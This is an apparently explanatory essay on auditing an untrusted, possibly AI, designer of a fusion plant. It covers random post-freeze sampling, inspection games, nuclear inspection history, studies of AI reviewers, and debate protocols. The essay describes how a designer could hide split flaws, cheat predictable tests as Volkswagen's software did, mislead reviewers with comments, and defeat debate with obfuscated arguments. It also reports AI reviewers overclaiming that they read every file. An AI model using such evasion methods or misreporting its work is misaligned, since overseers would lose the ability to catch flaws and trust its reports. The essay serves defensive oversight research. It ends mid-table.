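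3. Draw the number in public. The reviewers might announce a week ahead that they will use the result of a particular state lottery.
4. Shuffle the 25 components with that number and deal them into five groups of five, one for each team. If there is money for only one team, it takes the first group.
5. Review each group in depth, together with everything that joins its components to each other or to the rest of the plant. That includes pipes, cables, control signals, shared rooms and the component at the far end of each link.
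6. Widen the search after a finding, under a rule written before the draw.

Anyone can use the published number to repeat the shuffle and confirm that the reviewers didn't choose an easy group. The number has to come from outside the project, because if the reviewers calculated it from the frozen files, the designer could keep making trivial changes before the freeze, such as moving a label, until it got a draw that suited it.

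Following the links in step 5 greatly improves the odds of finding the whole tritium leak. Suppose there is money for one group of five. The chance that it contains the coolant loop, the heat exchanger and the ventilation together is 1 in 230. But each of these is linked to the other two, so a team that draws any one of them will reach the whole leak. The chance of drawing at least one is about 50%. This works only if the team knows the links, and in the earlier example the designer's documents left out both links to the ventilation.

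Reviewers should write down beforehand how a flaw will widen the audit, because it is tempting to call any finding an isolated case when a project is waiting. For example, a mistake in one valve might lead to a check of every valve of that type, and a flaw between two modules might lead to a check of every link between them. If a flaw looks deliberate, the reviewers stop sampling and either examine the whole plant or reject the design. The wider search also needs its own budget. Otherwise, the designer could plant an obvious decoy to use up the money for the remaining random checks.

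After a repair, the reviewers freeze the revised files and draw a new random sample from the full list of components. If they left out the components they had already audited, the designer would know it could put the next flaw in one of those.

### Why the draw has to follow the freeze

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, starting with arms control. In an *inspection game*, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule that they might gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this as an extension of an ordinary statistical test. Someone who tests a sample of bolts can assume that nobody has arranged the bad ones to avoid the sample, but in an inspection game the inspected party knows how the test works and chooses its violation accordingly. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty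 and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal scheme as one that makes legal behaviour the better choice for the inspected party.

Suppose the reviewers can review only half the plant in depth, and that this review always finds any flaw in that half. The designer gains 1 point for a hidden flaw that survives and loses 3 points for one that the reviewers find. The designer's points are then as follows.

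| Designer's choice | Reviewers examine half A | Reviewers examine half B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in half A | −3 | 1 |
| Flaw in half B | 1 | −3 |
| No flaw | 0 | 0 |

If the reviewers announce their choice before the freeze, the designer puts the flaw in the other half and gets 1 point every time. If they wait until after the freeze and toss a coin, a flaw in either half gets the designer an average of (1 − 3) / 2 = −1 point, so the designer does better by being honest. The reviewers do the same work in both cases. They can tell the designer in advance that they will toss a coin, as long as nobody knows the result before the freeze.

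With these points, a flaw is worth planting only if the chance of discovery is below 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Real reviewers miss some flaws. If they recognise only 40% of the flaws in the half they examine, and a coin toss decides which half that is, they will discover a planted flaw 20% of the time, so planting it is worthwhile again.

The points are invented, and nobody knows the real values for an AI. An AI that expects its operators to replace it soon whatever happens may have little to lose. In that case no realistic audit would deter it, though the audit could still find the flaw.

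### How many draws it takes

A known link leads a team from one part of a flaw to the next. If the reviewers don't know of any link, only luck will put both parts in front of the same team. Suppose each draw deals out the whole plant, and five teams review the five groups. Any component shares its group with 4 of the other 24, so a given pair ends up together with probability 4/24 = 1/6. The chance that the pair is still apart after r draws is

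(5/6)^r,

which falls below 1% at the 26th draw. For a given triple, the chance of sharing a group in one draw is 4/24 × 3/23 = 1/46.

A flaw with no known link between its parts is probably hard to spot, so we assume a detection rate of 15%. Each draw then has a 0.15 / 6 = 2.5% chance of finding a two-component flaw. If the teams' misses are independent, the totals are as follows.

| Draws | Pair together at least once | Two-component flaw found | Triple together at least once | Three-component flaw found |
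|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| 12 | 89% | 26% | 23% | 4% |
| 26 | 99% | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 92% | 89% | 28% |

After 26 draws, at least one team has almost certainly reviewed the pair together, but the chance that the reviewers find the flaw is still less than half. Twelve draws are enough to raise that chance above the 25% threshold from the payoff table, so an audit can deter a designer with far fewer draws than it needs to find flaws reliably.

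Random dealing also wastes effort because it puts some pairs together repeatedly and others never. The reviewers could instead shuffle the components into the orthogonal grid after the freeze, which brings every pair together once in six divisions. But at a detection rate of 15%, this raises the chance of finding the flaw only from 14% to 15%. Better reviewers would help much more, since seven random draws at a detection rate of 60% would do slightly better than 26 at 15%.

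### When every team misses the same flaw

The 48% assumes that each team has an independent chance of recognising the flaw. But some flaws are harder to recognise than others, and teams with the same training and software tend to miss the same ones. A detection rate of 15% is an average, and different mixes of easy and hard flaws could produce it.

| What lies behind the 15% average | Flaw found in 26 draws |
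|---|---|
| Every team has a 15% chance with every flaw | 48% |
| Teams have a 60% chance with a quarter of flaws and none with the rest | 23% |
| Every team recognises 15% of flaws and no team recognises the rest | 15% |

In the last case, reviewing the same pair again achieves nothing, and a capable designer would aim for flaws that no team recognises. Changing the teams between draws may help more than adding draws. Reviewers can reduce the problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds, tools and data sources, and by keeping one team's conclusions from the next until both have finished.

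### Vertical slices at American reactors

US nuclear inspectors have sampled in depth for decades. The NRC's *Safety System Functional Inspection (SSFI)* (1996) describes a "deep vertical slice", in which a team takes one or two safety systems and follows each through its design, operation, maintenance, testing and quality assurance. Most of the components the team examines belong to the chosen system, and the rest belong to systems that support it or depend on it. If an inspector finds a wrongly set switch on one motor-driven valve, the team looks at how the plant controls such switches in general.

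In one NRC procedure for design inspections, specialists in every relevant field, from structures to electronics, review the same sampled systems, and the NRC then looks for common causes behind their findings. For new reactors, the NRC picks two systems, and one criterion is whether a system's design involves interfaces between disciplines or companies.

*Design Control*, a guide for NRC inspectors by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reports that inspections and reviews in the early to mid-1990s revealed broad weaknesses in how some plants managed their designs. Safety reports no longer matched the plants or their operating procedures, and some errors affected equipment that the plants were required to have working. Most findings from the later engineering inspections fell into the lowest category of significance, though several ranked higher, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). An NRC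 working group valued the inspections because they exposed defects that routine checks would have missed.

NRC inspectors choose their samples by judgement. Pederson (2006), in *Component Design Bases Inspection (CDBI)*, describes a version in which each team sampled 15 to 20 high-risk components with little design margin, plus a few operator actions. The 1996 procedure also recommends telling plants in advance which system the team will inspect, because the documents for older plants may be scattered among several companies.

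Staff at the Columbia plant in Washington state began preparing in December 2015 for inspections in May and June 2016. According to the Utilities Service Alliance, a cooperative of nuclear plant owners, they assessed themselves, fixed the gaps they found, studied violations at other plants and compiled a history of the violations their inspectors had reported. Such preparation is useful if the staff are honest, because faults get fixed. But an untrusted designer with six months' notice could move a flaw from the chosen system to another. If the notice comes after a design freeze, the designer can only use the time to prepare its explanations.

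### The mirror-image drawing at Diablo Canyon

In September 1981 the NRC licensed the first reactor at Diablo Canyon, in California, to load fuel and run at low power. Six days later the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported a mistake in the earthquake calculations. The plant's two reactors are mirror images, and engineers had used a drawing of the second to analyse equipment and pipes in the first. Someone who checked only the drawing, or only the arithmetic, might have found nothing wrong.

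The NRC suspended the licence in November and ordered an independent check of the design, described in its *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983). Four companies led by Teledyne Engineering Services did the work. The NRC approved them only after looking into their competence, finances and any earlier involvement with the plant.

The reviewers began with samples. For earthquake safety, they first examined the building with the most safety equipment. They found errors in the earthquake sample and recommended further checks and samples, and in early 1982 PG&E extended its own review to every structure, system and component that mattered for safety. For other aspects of the design, the reviewers sampled three systems: backup feedwater, control room ventilation and part of the electrical supply. That sample raised five general concerns, and they checked the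 rest of the plant for those concerns only. The project therefore widened the two reviews by different amounts, depending on what the reviewers found in the first samples.

By the end of June 1983 the reviewers had opened 321 files, each for a question or concern.

| Outcome | Files |
|---|---|
| Finding: the design broke the licensing criteria or exceeded operating limits | 25 |
| Combined with one of those findings | 47 |
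| Lesser error or departure from procedure | 137 |
| No valid concern | 108 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

PG&E had to modify several buildings and strengthen or move many pipe supports. According to Teledyne Engineering Services' *IDVP Final Report* (1983), the most common basic cause behind the files was poor control of design interfaces, where one group of designers passed information to another. Lara and colleagues point out that US rules require companies to control these interfaces.

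The NRC's staff concluded that the effort had identified all the significant design deficiencies. That may be fair for honest engineers who cooperated, but the method would need changes for an untrusted designer. The reviewers picked their samples for importance and variety, so nobody can use the results to estimate how many errors the unsampled parts contained. They also relied partly on the project's own lists. For example, to check the restraints that hold broken pipes in place, they chose 12 using the project's index of about 210 calculations. A dishonest designer could have left the worst calculation out of the index.

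### Volkswagen's emissions software

Random selection does little good if the test is predictable. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015.

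According to the notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which closely followed the official test procedure. Even if the EPA had picked cars at random from every dealer in the country, the affected ones would still have passed.

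Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, tested three diesel vehicles on the road as well as in the laboratory and got puzzling results. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), says their analysis raised the questions that led EPA and CARB to investigate. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after the agencies demanded an explanation.

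Control software in the example plant could cheat in the same way, by running tritium extraction at full capacity whenever conditions matched a standard acceptance test. Reviewers should therefore draw the test conditions at random too, after the freeze. These might include the coolant temperature, the plasma power and which pump is out of service, and some draws should include accident conditions. The software should receive its inputs in the same form as in the real plant, so that it can't distinguish a simulation from normal running. Once the plant is built, reviewers can make unannounced measurements with their own instruments, as the researchers did on the road.

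### Weighting the draw by hazard

A uniform random draw is as likely to select a given pair of harmless components as a pair that could release tritium. Reviewers will want to favour the dangerous parts. Suppose each draw selects one group of five components, and reviewers reserve four of the five places for the ten components on the tritium route. The chance that a given pair is selected together then changes as follows.

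| Pair | Plain draw | Weighted draw | Weighted four times in five, otherwise plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the tritium route | 3.3% | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| One on the route | 3.3% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Neither on the route | 3.3% | 0% | 0.7% |

The weighted draw is four times as likely as a plain draw to select two tritium components together. But it never selects two components from outside the tritium route, because only one place is open to them. The coils and quench protection are both outside the route, so a designer that learned the rule could hide a flaw in the magnets with no risk of this part of the audit finding it. Using a plain draw one time in five would allow the coils and quench protection to be selected together, while only slightly reducing coverage of tritium.

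In an inspection game, good weights give the designer no reason to prefer one hiding place over another. Every combination has some chance of review, and those that could do more harm have a higher chance. The reviewers can publish these weights safely, but they need to estimate the harm themselves. The NRC's 1996 procedure suggests consulting the plant's own risk study when choosing a system. An untrusted designer who wrote that study could lower a component's score to keep the component out of the sample.

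### The cost of deep samples

The pilot inspection at Columbia was part of an effort to cut such visits from five weeks to three. If six people take three weeks to review one group in depth, each review takes 18 person-weeks, and reviewing all 130 groups in the 26 full draws would take nearly 50 person-years. This estimate is rough, and a first-of-a-kind plant would probably need longer reviews than a familiar reactor.

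The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is moving towards less inspection. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) presents an NRC staff proposal that, together with changes already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%, from about 2,000 a year at a typical site with two reactors. One of the approved changes reduced the main engineering inspection team from seven people to six. The staff argued that the plants had improved, because the number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years.

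This argument, like the NRC's 1989 decision against broad searches, suits reactors with a long record better than a new fusion plant. The staff also considered how many findings each procedure produced per hour of inspection. Cutting procedures on that basis would be risky with an untrusted designer, because a procedure may find nothing where the flaws are best hidden.

A smaller audit of two full draws is feasible, since it needs ten deep reviews, or a little under four person-years. At a detection rate of 15%, it would find a two-component flaw with no known link only about 5% of the time. But every component comes up once in each full draw, so if a flaw's parts all connect directly to one another, a team that follows the links from any one of them will review all the parts together. Two draws would put the tritium leak in front of at least two teams. If each team has a 60% chance of finding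 it and their misses are independent, at least one would find it at least 84% of the time. The reviewers would therefore get more from a small audit if they first spent time on their own list of links.

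## How much of the design each reviewer should see

The audit calculation used detection rates of 15% and 60% and assigned five components to each team. A larger block can contain more flaws in their entirety, but the detection rate may fall because the reviewer has less time for each component. Several experiments in 2026, all on software or chip designs, measured parts of this trade-off.

### Narrow and wide reviews of a chip

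In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents adapt a chip design that encrypts data, signs messages and guards secret keys. The older version had four flaws that the standard tests could not reveal, because those tests only compare outputs for well-formed inputs. Two flaws were in the part that guards the keys, and two were in the verifier, which should reject invalid signatures.

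One custody flaw came from a shared component. The chip has a single hash unit, a circuit that turns data into a short code. Both the random number generator and the key wrap, which encrypts a secret key for storage, use it. Nothing stopped them from using it at the same time, and hostile software on the host computer could exploit this to recover a wrapped key. Every output of the chip would still be correct. The shared pipe at Calvert Cliffs was a similar problem.

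The researchers then gave the old design to fresh sessions of one AI model. The instructions named the files of one part in 54 sessions and named no part in another 12.

| Flaw | One part named | Whole design, plain request | Whole design, detailed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hash unit | 27 of 27 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Host chooses an input to the key wrap | 27 of 27 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Verifier lacks some format checks | 27 of 27 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
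| Verifier doesn't check the size of some numbers | 27 of 27 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The detailed request included claims about the design that pointed to both flawed parts, so the plain request is the fairer test of an undirected review.

Naming the part was clearly helpful for finding the verifier flaws. But the researchers chose the two parts because they knew where the flaws were, and the same AI model had already found all four. A real review would have to cover every part, which takes more sessions. If each session reviewing the whole design has a 1-in-6 chance of finding the last flaw, 13 independent sessions would find it about 91% of the time.

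The reviewers of the whole design found the flaw involving the shared hash unit with little trouble. The narrow reviewers found it too, because the custody files included the logic for sharing the unit. Nobody tested a division that put the two users of the hash unit in separate pieces, as an untrusted designer might. So the experiment supports using small pieces to find familiar kinds of flaw that fit inside one piece, but leaves open whether reviewers would find a flaw that someone deliberately split between pieces.

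A rough calculation shows that the best block size depends on how many components a flaw involves and how reviewers draw the blocks. Suppose a narrow review always finds a flaw that fits inside its block, while a wide review finds any flaw one time in six. Random blocks of five also have a one-in-six chance of containing a given pair of components, so the two methods are equally good at finding two-component flaws. For a flaw with three components, the random blocks' chance drops to 1 in 46, so wide review is much better. Narrow review does better when reviewers draw blocks around likely flaws, for example by putting the coolant loop, the heat exchanger and the ventilation in one block.

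### Planted flaws and formal checks

Narrow review did much worse on some new flaws. A program planted eight flaws in the newer version of the chip, each a random edit to a single line, and the instructions again named the affected part. Reviewers found the verifier flaws in all 20 sessions but the custody flaws in only 3 of 20. Park and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. A small change to a rule may be harder to notice than a missing mechanism, and the custody edits were further from the comments stating the rules they broke.

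Formal checks caught all four custody flaws. In a *formal check*, software tries to prove mathematically that a design can never break a stated rule, such as "the hash unit never has two users at once". The check found a violation on the old chip in the third clock cycle after a reset, and proved that the rule always holds on the new chip.

The score is perfect partly because the researchers kept a planted custody flaw only if a formal check failed on it. They also added one of the checks for this experiment. A proof covers only the rule that someone wrote down, so a hash unit with one user at a time could still leak a secret in some other way. Formal checks therefore suit rules that reviewers can state exactly, and using them for those rules leaves reviewers more time to look for dangers that no rule covers.

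Narrow scope also caused false alarms. In 24 sessions on code without planted flaws, reviewers raised three false alarms, all about how the hash unit passes from one user to the next. The problem was real in the code they were reviewing, but a circuit outside that code prevented any harm. A reviewer who sees only the heat exchanger might object to a pressure surge that a relief valve in another block already handles. The objection is still worth keeping as a question for the other block's reviewer, who can check that the valve exists and is big enough.

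### Reviewers who don't read everything

A reviewer who receives the whole design may not read all of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models to review five sets of files, each small enough for the models to read in full (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). The models left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

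The models reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time if they hadn't. When the researchers required some of the models to delegate work to other agents, the models covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Plant reviewers should therefore use software to record which files and lines each AI reviewer opened, rather than accept the AI's own account, and should assign the unread ones to someone else.

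A reviewer can open the right file and still miss the flaw in it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The best reviewer caught 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Across six leading models, reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%.

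Bug detection fell as changes got larger or mixed more kinds of files. The size of the surrounding program had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for the size of the change. This suggests that reviewers can have access to the whole plant design without much harm, as long as the part they must judge is small. But bugs visible in the change itself were much easier to catch than those that required knowledge from elsewhere. *Antares* (2026) also reports that performance in locating security flaws collapsed once a flaw involved five or more files.

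In one of the cases that Yang and colleagues examined, every model reviewing the code accepted a fault because it relied on a comment and the author's description of what the code was supposed to do. An untrusted designer could write such comments to mislead reviewers. Reviewers could remove the comments from some copies of the files, as they would remove component names.

### Adding context to a small piece

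*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether reviewers do better when they can see the code around a change. It used 199 cases in which several ordinary-looking software changes combine into a security hole, each confirmed by running an attack on the finished program. Ten AI reviewers approved an average of 24.8% of this vulnerable code when they saw only the combined changes, and 16.4% when the whole codebase was available.

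The benefit varied widely. One reviewer's approvals fell from 27.6% to 13.1%, while another's stayed at 9.5%. A much smaller model, tested separately, got worse with the extra code, approving 70.9% instead of 59.8%. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) also found that more context doesn't always help.

The researchers kept only about half of some 400 candidate cases. They rejected many because the attack didn't work reliably or the split into separate changes looked forced. The approval rates therefore can't show how often reviewers miss flaws in everyday work. All the reviewers also saw the changes together, so the experiment didn't test what happens when different reviewers each see only one.

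*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle course, a system that reviews one function of a program at a time, together with the code it directly uses and a short summary of the whole project. The summary covers what the program is for, who uses it, what needs protection, what information leaves it and where outsiders can reach it. The system found 20 of 35 real flaws in program logic, more than AI models found by examining functions in isolation or exploring the whole codebase freely. It also raised many false alarms, averaging 342 per run for one program.

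A similar summary of the fusion plant could fit on a page. It would list where the tritium and the stored energy are, where people work, and how air and water leave the site. A reviewer of the heat exchanger would then know that air from the turbine hall goes straight outside. The reviewers have to write the summary themselves, because an untrusted designer could falsely describe the steam as clean.

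### Telling reviewers to look for attacks

Instructions made a bigger difference than context for most of the models that Steinberg and Gal tested both ways. They told five AI reviewers to act as attackers and to reject a change only if they could write a working attack, and the reviewers approved between 3.0% and 17.6% of the vulnerable code. The small model's approval rate fell the most, from 59.8% to 11.6%. The weakest reviewer's rate fell from 27.6% to 17.6%, a smaller improvement than it got from seeing the whole codebase.

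The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new instructions, because the researchers had selected the cases using reviewers with ordinary instructions. A designer who expects attack-minded reviewers could also prepare for them. With the new instructions, the small model had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, measured on 608 changes that popular software projects had accepted. The researchers give no such rate for the other four reviewers, or for the small model with ordinary instructions.

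That gap matters because Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found that a change of wording can raise detection and false alarms together. They asked eight AI models either to verify that code followed security guidelines or to identify violations. When asked to identify violations in C and C++ programs, the models on average flagged about 20 percentage points more of the vulnerable code and about 18 points more of the safe code, so they were hardly better at telling the two apart.

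Requiring a working attack may help avoid this, because a vague suspicion doesn't count. Neither study tested that explanation directly. In a plant review, the equivalent would be a complete accident sequence with quantities, such as "tritium passes through the heat exchanger, the steam leaks, and the vent releases 150 milligrams a day". A second reviewer can then calculate whether the sequence could happen.

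### Measured detection of deliberate sabotage

Two related studies come closer to the problem of an untrusted designer, because someone deliberately made the flaws hard to find. Auditing Sabotage Bench (2026) uses nine machine learning research projects. A researcher prepared an honest version of each and one or two sabotaged versions that changed the main finding. The reviewers were three AI models, and people who had AI help and two hours per project. They received a version that had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, rated how suspicious it was, and proposed up to five fixes.

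*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is the follow-up. One expert carried out ten new research projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions, with 33 flaws in total. Twenty-five people with AI help looked for the flaws in 104 audits of 90 minutes each. They had the full record of the work and could run experiments, while the AI reviewers could only read.

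In the table, the suspicion score is the chance that a reviewer rates a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Study | Reviewers | Suspicion score | Flaws correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing Sabotage Bench | Best AI model | 0.77 | 53% |
| Auditing Sabotage Bench | People with AI help | 0.68 | 54% |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Best AI models | 0.73–0.74 | up to 32% |
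| Shenoy and colleagues | People with AI help | 0.59 | 17% |

The first study's figures count a reviewer as right if any of its five proposed fixes was correct. The reviewers' first choice was right less often, 42% of the time for the AI and 38% for people. The best AI found nearly all the sabotage that involved plain errors in code or mathematics. Poor design choices were much harder to find, and the researchers thought the omission of something essential was the hardest to spot. A plant reviewer would have the same difficulty noticing a missing relief valve.

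The 17% in the second study is only coincidentally close to the 15% assumed earlier for flaws with no known link between their parts. Reviewers who found one flaw could still miss others. In one project, all five human reviewers at least partly recognised one serious flaw, but none recognised the other two. Even when Shenoy and colleagues combined every human and AI report, 13 of the 33 flaws lacked a full diagnosis.

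People also wrongly suspected 35% of the honest projects. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 98% of the projects they suspected would be honest. This is less of a problem for a plant, because reviewers can require a repair without proving intent. But they do need to identify the flaw, so the last column of the table matters more to them than the suspicion score.

### From code to a power plant

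These percentages can't serve as detection rates for a physical plant. A chip's code specifies its logic completely, so software can check a rule against every possible state. A plant also depends on welds, wear and tritium seeping through metal. Formal checks could prove that the control software never switches off quench protection and its backup together, but they can't prove that a valve doesn't leak. Reviewers need calculations and tests of real components for that.

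AI reviewers may also do worse on a plant because they have seen far more public code than fusion designs. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on a company's private code, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the change itself, against 46.1% in the open-source programs. An unpublished plant design is probably more like the private code, since a reviewer often needs facts from another discipline to recognise a flaw.

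On the other hand, plant reviewers can check a design against conservation laws, which have no counterpart in ordinary software. They may also have weeks to review a block, whereas the typical narrow review of the chip took six minutes.

The findings about reading and scope are more likely to carry over than the exact rates. A reviewer who never opens the ventilation drawings can't see what is wrong with them, and people as well as AI models have limited attention. A separate team could insert flaws into an existing plant design, and the reviewers could measure their own rates by checking it in blocks of different sizes. The flaws should include missing parts and combinations that cross boundaries, because random edits alone would be a poor guide to what a capable designer might hide.

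## Using AI assistants to divide the design

A real plant has far more than 25 components, so reviewers will want AI help sorting them into blocks. But an assistant that chooses the blocks has much the same power as a designer that chooses the modules. If the assistant is dishonest, or just wrong, it can split a flaw between two teams.

Reviewers can limit how much of the work they give to an AI assistant. Once they have a dependency matrix, an ordinary search program can find a good grouping, and anyone can recalculate its score. The assistant is mainly useful for listing the links and judging how much harm each could carry. Reviewers can catch an invented link by checking the drawing, but they won't know to look for one the assistant left out. They can therefore take suggested links from any source, including the designer, but they shouldn't let an untrusted assistant delete a link or lower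 its points. They should also check the high-scoring suggestions, because many invented links would distort the blocks.

### The choice of assistant

The designer knows the plant best and could list its links in minutes. Relying on that list would be a form of what researchers call *consultancy*, in which a judge hears one expert model and decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with such a consultant than when two models argued opposite sides. In the experiments with people, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An untrusted designer could do the same when listing the plant's links.

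A weaker model may be safer if the reviewers have good reason to think it couldn't plan a deception. It could trace pipes and list the contents of each room, but it might not understand an unusual design well enough to see what matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and others in which all four kinds of oversight tested worked less well as the overseen model got stronger.

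Reviewers could also ask several models to list the links and then combine the lists, using models from different developers because these are less likely to share a hidden aim. If each of three models independently misses a link 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because models with similar training tend to miss the same things, as review teams do.

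The last option is to have two models argue, with one rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes. This has the most developed theory.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then judges which one gave the most true, useful information.

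In later versions, one model, the proposer, breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the other, the critic, picks the weakest. Suppose the proposer claims that at most 0.8 milligrams of tritium a day reach the steam. It supports this with sub-claims about the pressure in the coolant, the area of the metal and the coating on the tubes. The critic picks the coating. The proposer says it survives every temperature swing and cites a test. The critic replies that the test stopped at 400°C, while the tubes reach 500°C. A person can check those two numbers without understanding the rest of the heat exchanger.

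If each claim has ten sub-claims, three rounds lead to 1,000 possible final claims, but the person checks only one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of human checks grows only logarithmically. The prediction assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and whether real language models behave this way is an open question.

The rules of the review also matter. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made a statement, so that the opponent could later question a copy that didn't know how the debate had developed. A reviewer could use this to settle what the AI meant by a phrase like "secondary-side purity". The judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026)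 are to count a mathematical solution as wrong if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. Plant reviewers could similarly reject any claim that rests on a test report nobody can produce.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate works well if the critic can find the false sub-claim. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often keep the critic from finding it. They called the result an *obfuscated argument*. Both sides know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are false, and neither side knows which ones.

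A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. It picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer. After repeating this many times, it has probably assumed several false claims that nobody can identify, and it can use them to defend almost anything.

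Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest critic would have to factor the number to say which.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A reviewer has time to check 20 steps at random.

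| What the reviewer faces | Chance that all 20 checks look fine |
|---|---|
| A sound argument | 100% |
| One false step in 1,000 | 98% |
| 100 false steps in 1,000 | 12% |

If the reviewer starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, checking 20 steps and finding no errors would raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 50.5%. The reviewer would have to check 950 of the 1,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. An argument that fails only if 100 steps are false is much easier to test.

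Banning long, fragile arguments would also exclude many honest ones. One honest argument in the physics experiments had around 30 parts with less than half of it written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. The debaters also can't always write everything out for a person to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a human can judge may be too long for the AI to produce.

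In a plant, the 1,000 steps might be claims that 1,000 welds are tight, and the critic's evidence might be a tritium balance that doesn't close. The reviewers have the advantage that they can refuse approval without finding the leaking weld if their own calculation confirms the gap.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with an *estimator*, which only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The *prover* has to show where those estimates are wrong.

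1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover gains points if the new probabilities contradict the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction.
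5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

With k rounds still to go, the prover's points are

(1/ρ)^k × a × (outcome − p).

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and a is +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. In every round before the last, a random draw from the estimator's new probabilities decides the outcome. The number ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. Because later rounds count for more, an estimator that lies early loses more when it is caught than it gained by lying.

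The argument with one false step in 1,000 can be divided into ten large groups, each containing ten smaller groups of ten steps. The estimator knows that there is an error but not where, so it gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each large group 90%. When the prover picks a large group, the estimator gives each smaller group inside it 99%, and then each single step 99.9%. These figures are consistent with one another. A prover that claims 99.9% is too low gains 0.001 points if the step is true, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 points if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the false step, as the critic would in ordinary debate.

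Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it can answer every sub-claim and the argument isn't too fragile. They also proved that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average without using vastly more computing power. The second result holds even for fragile arguments, so in those cases the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims.

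The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so the answer about one particular plant could still be wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so developers would have to find one through training. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each breakdown. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about 4 × 10²² for 25.

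One researcher praised the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Another replied that obfuscation should now only cause true claims to be rejected. That would be an improvement for a power plant, because approving a dangerous design is worse than the expense of rejecting a safe one.

### What stability means for a plant

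The condition on fragile arguments is called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. If all n sub-claims are true and at least m must be true for the conclusion to hold, the smallest possible ρ is

n / (n − m + 1).

| Argument | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
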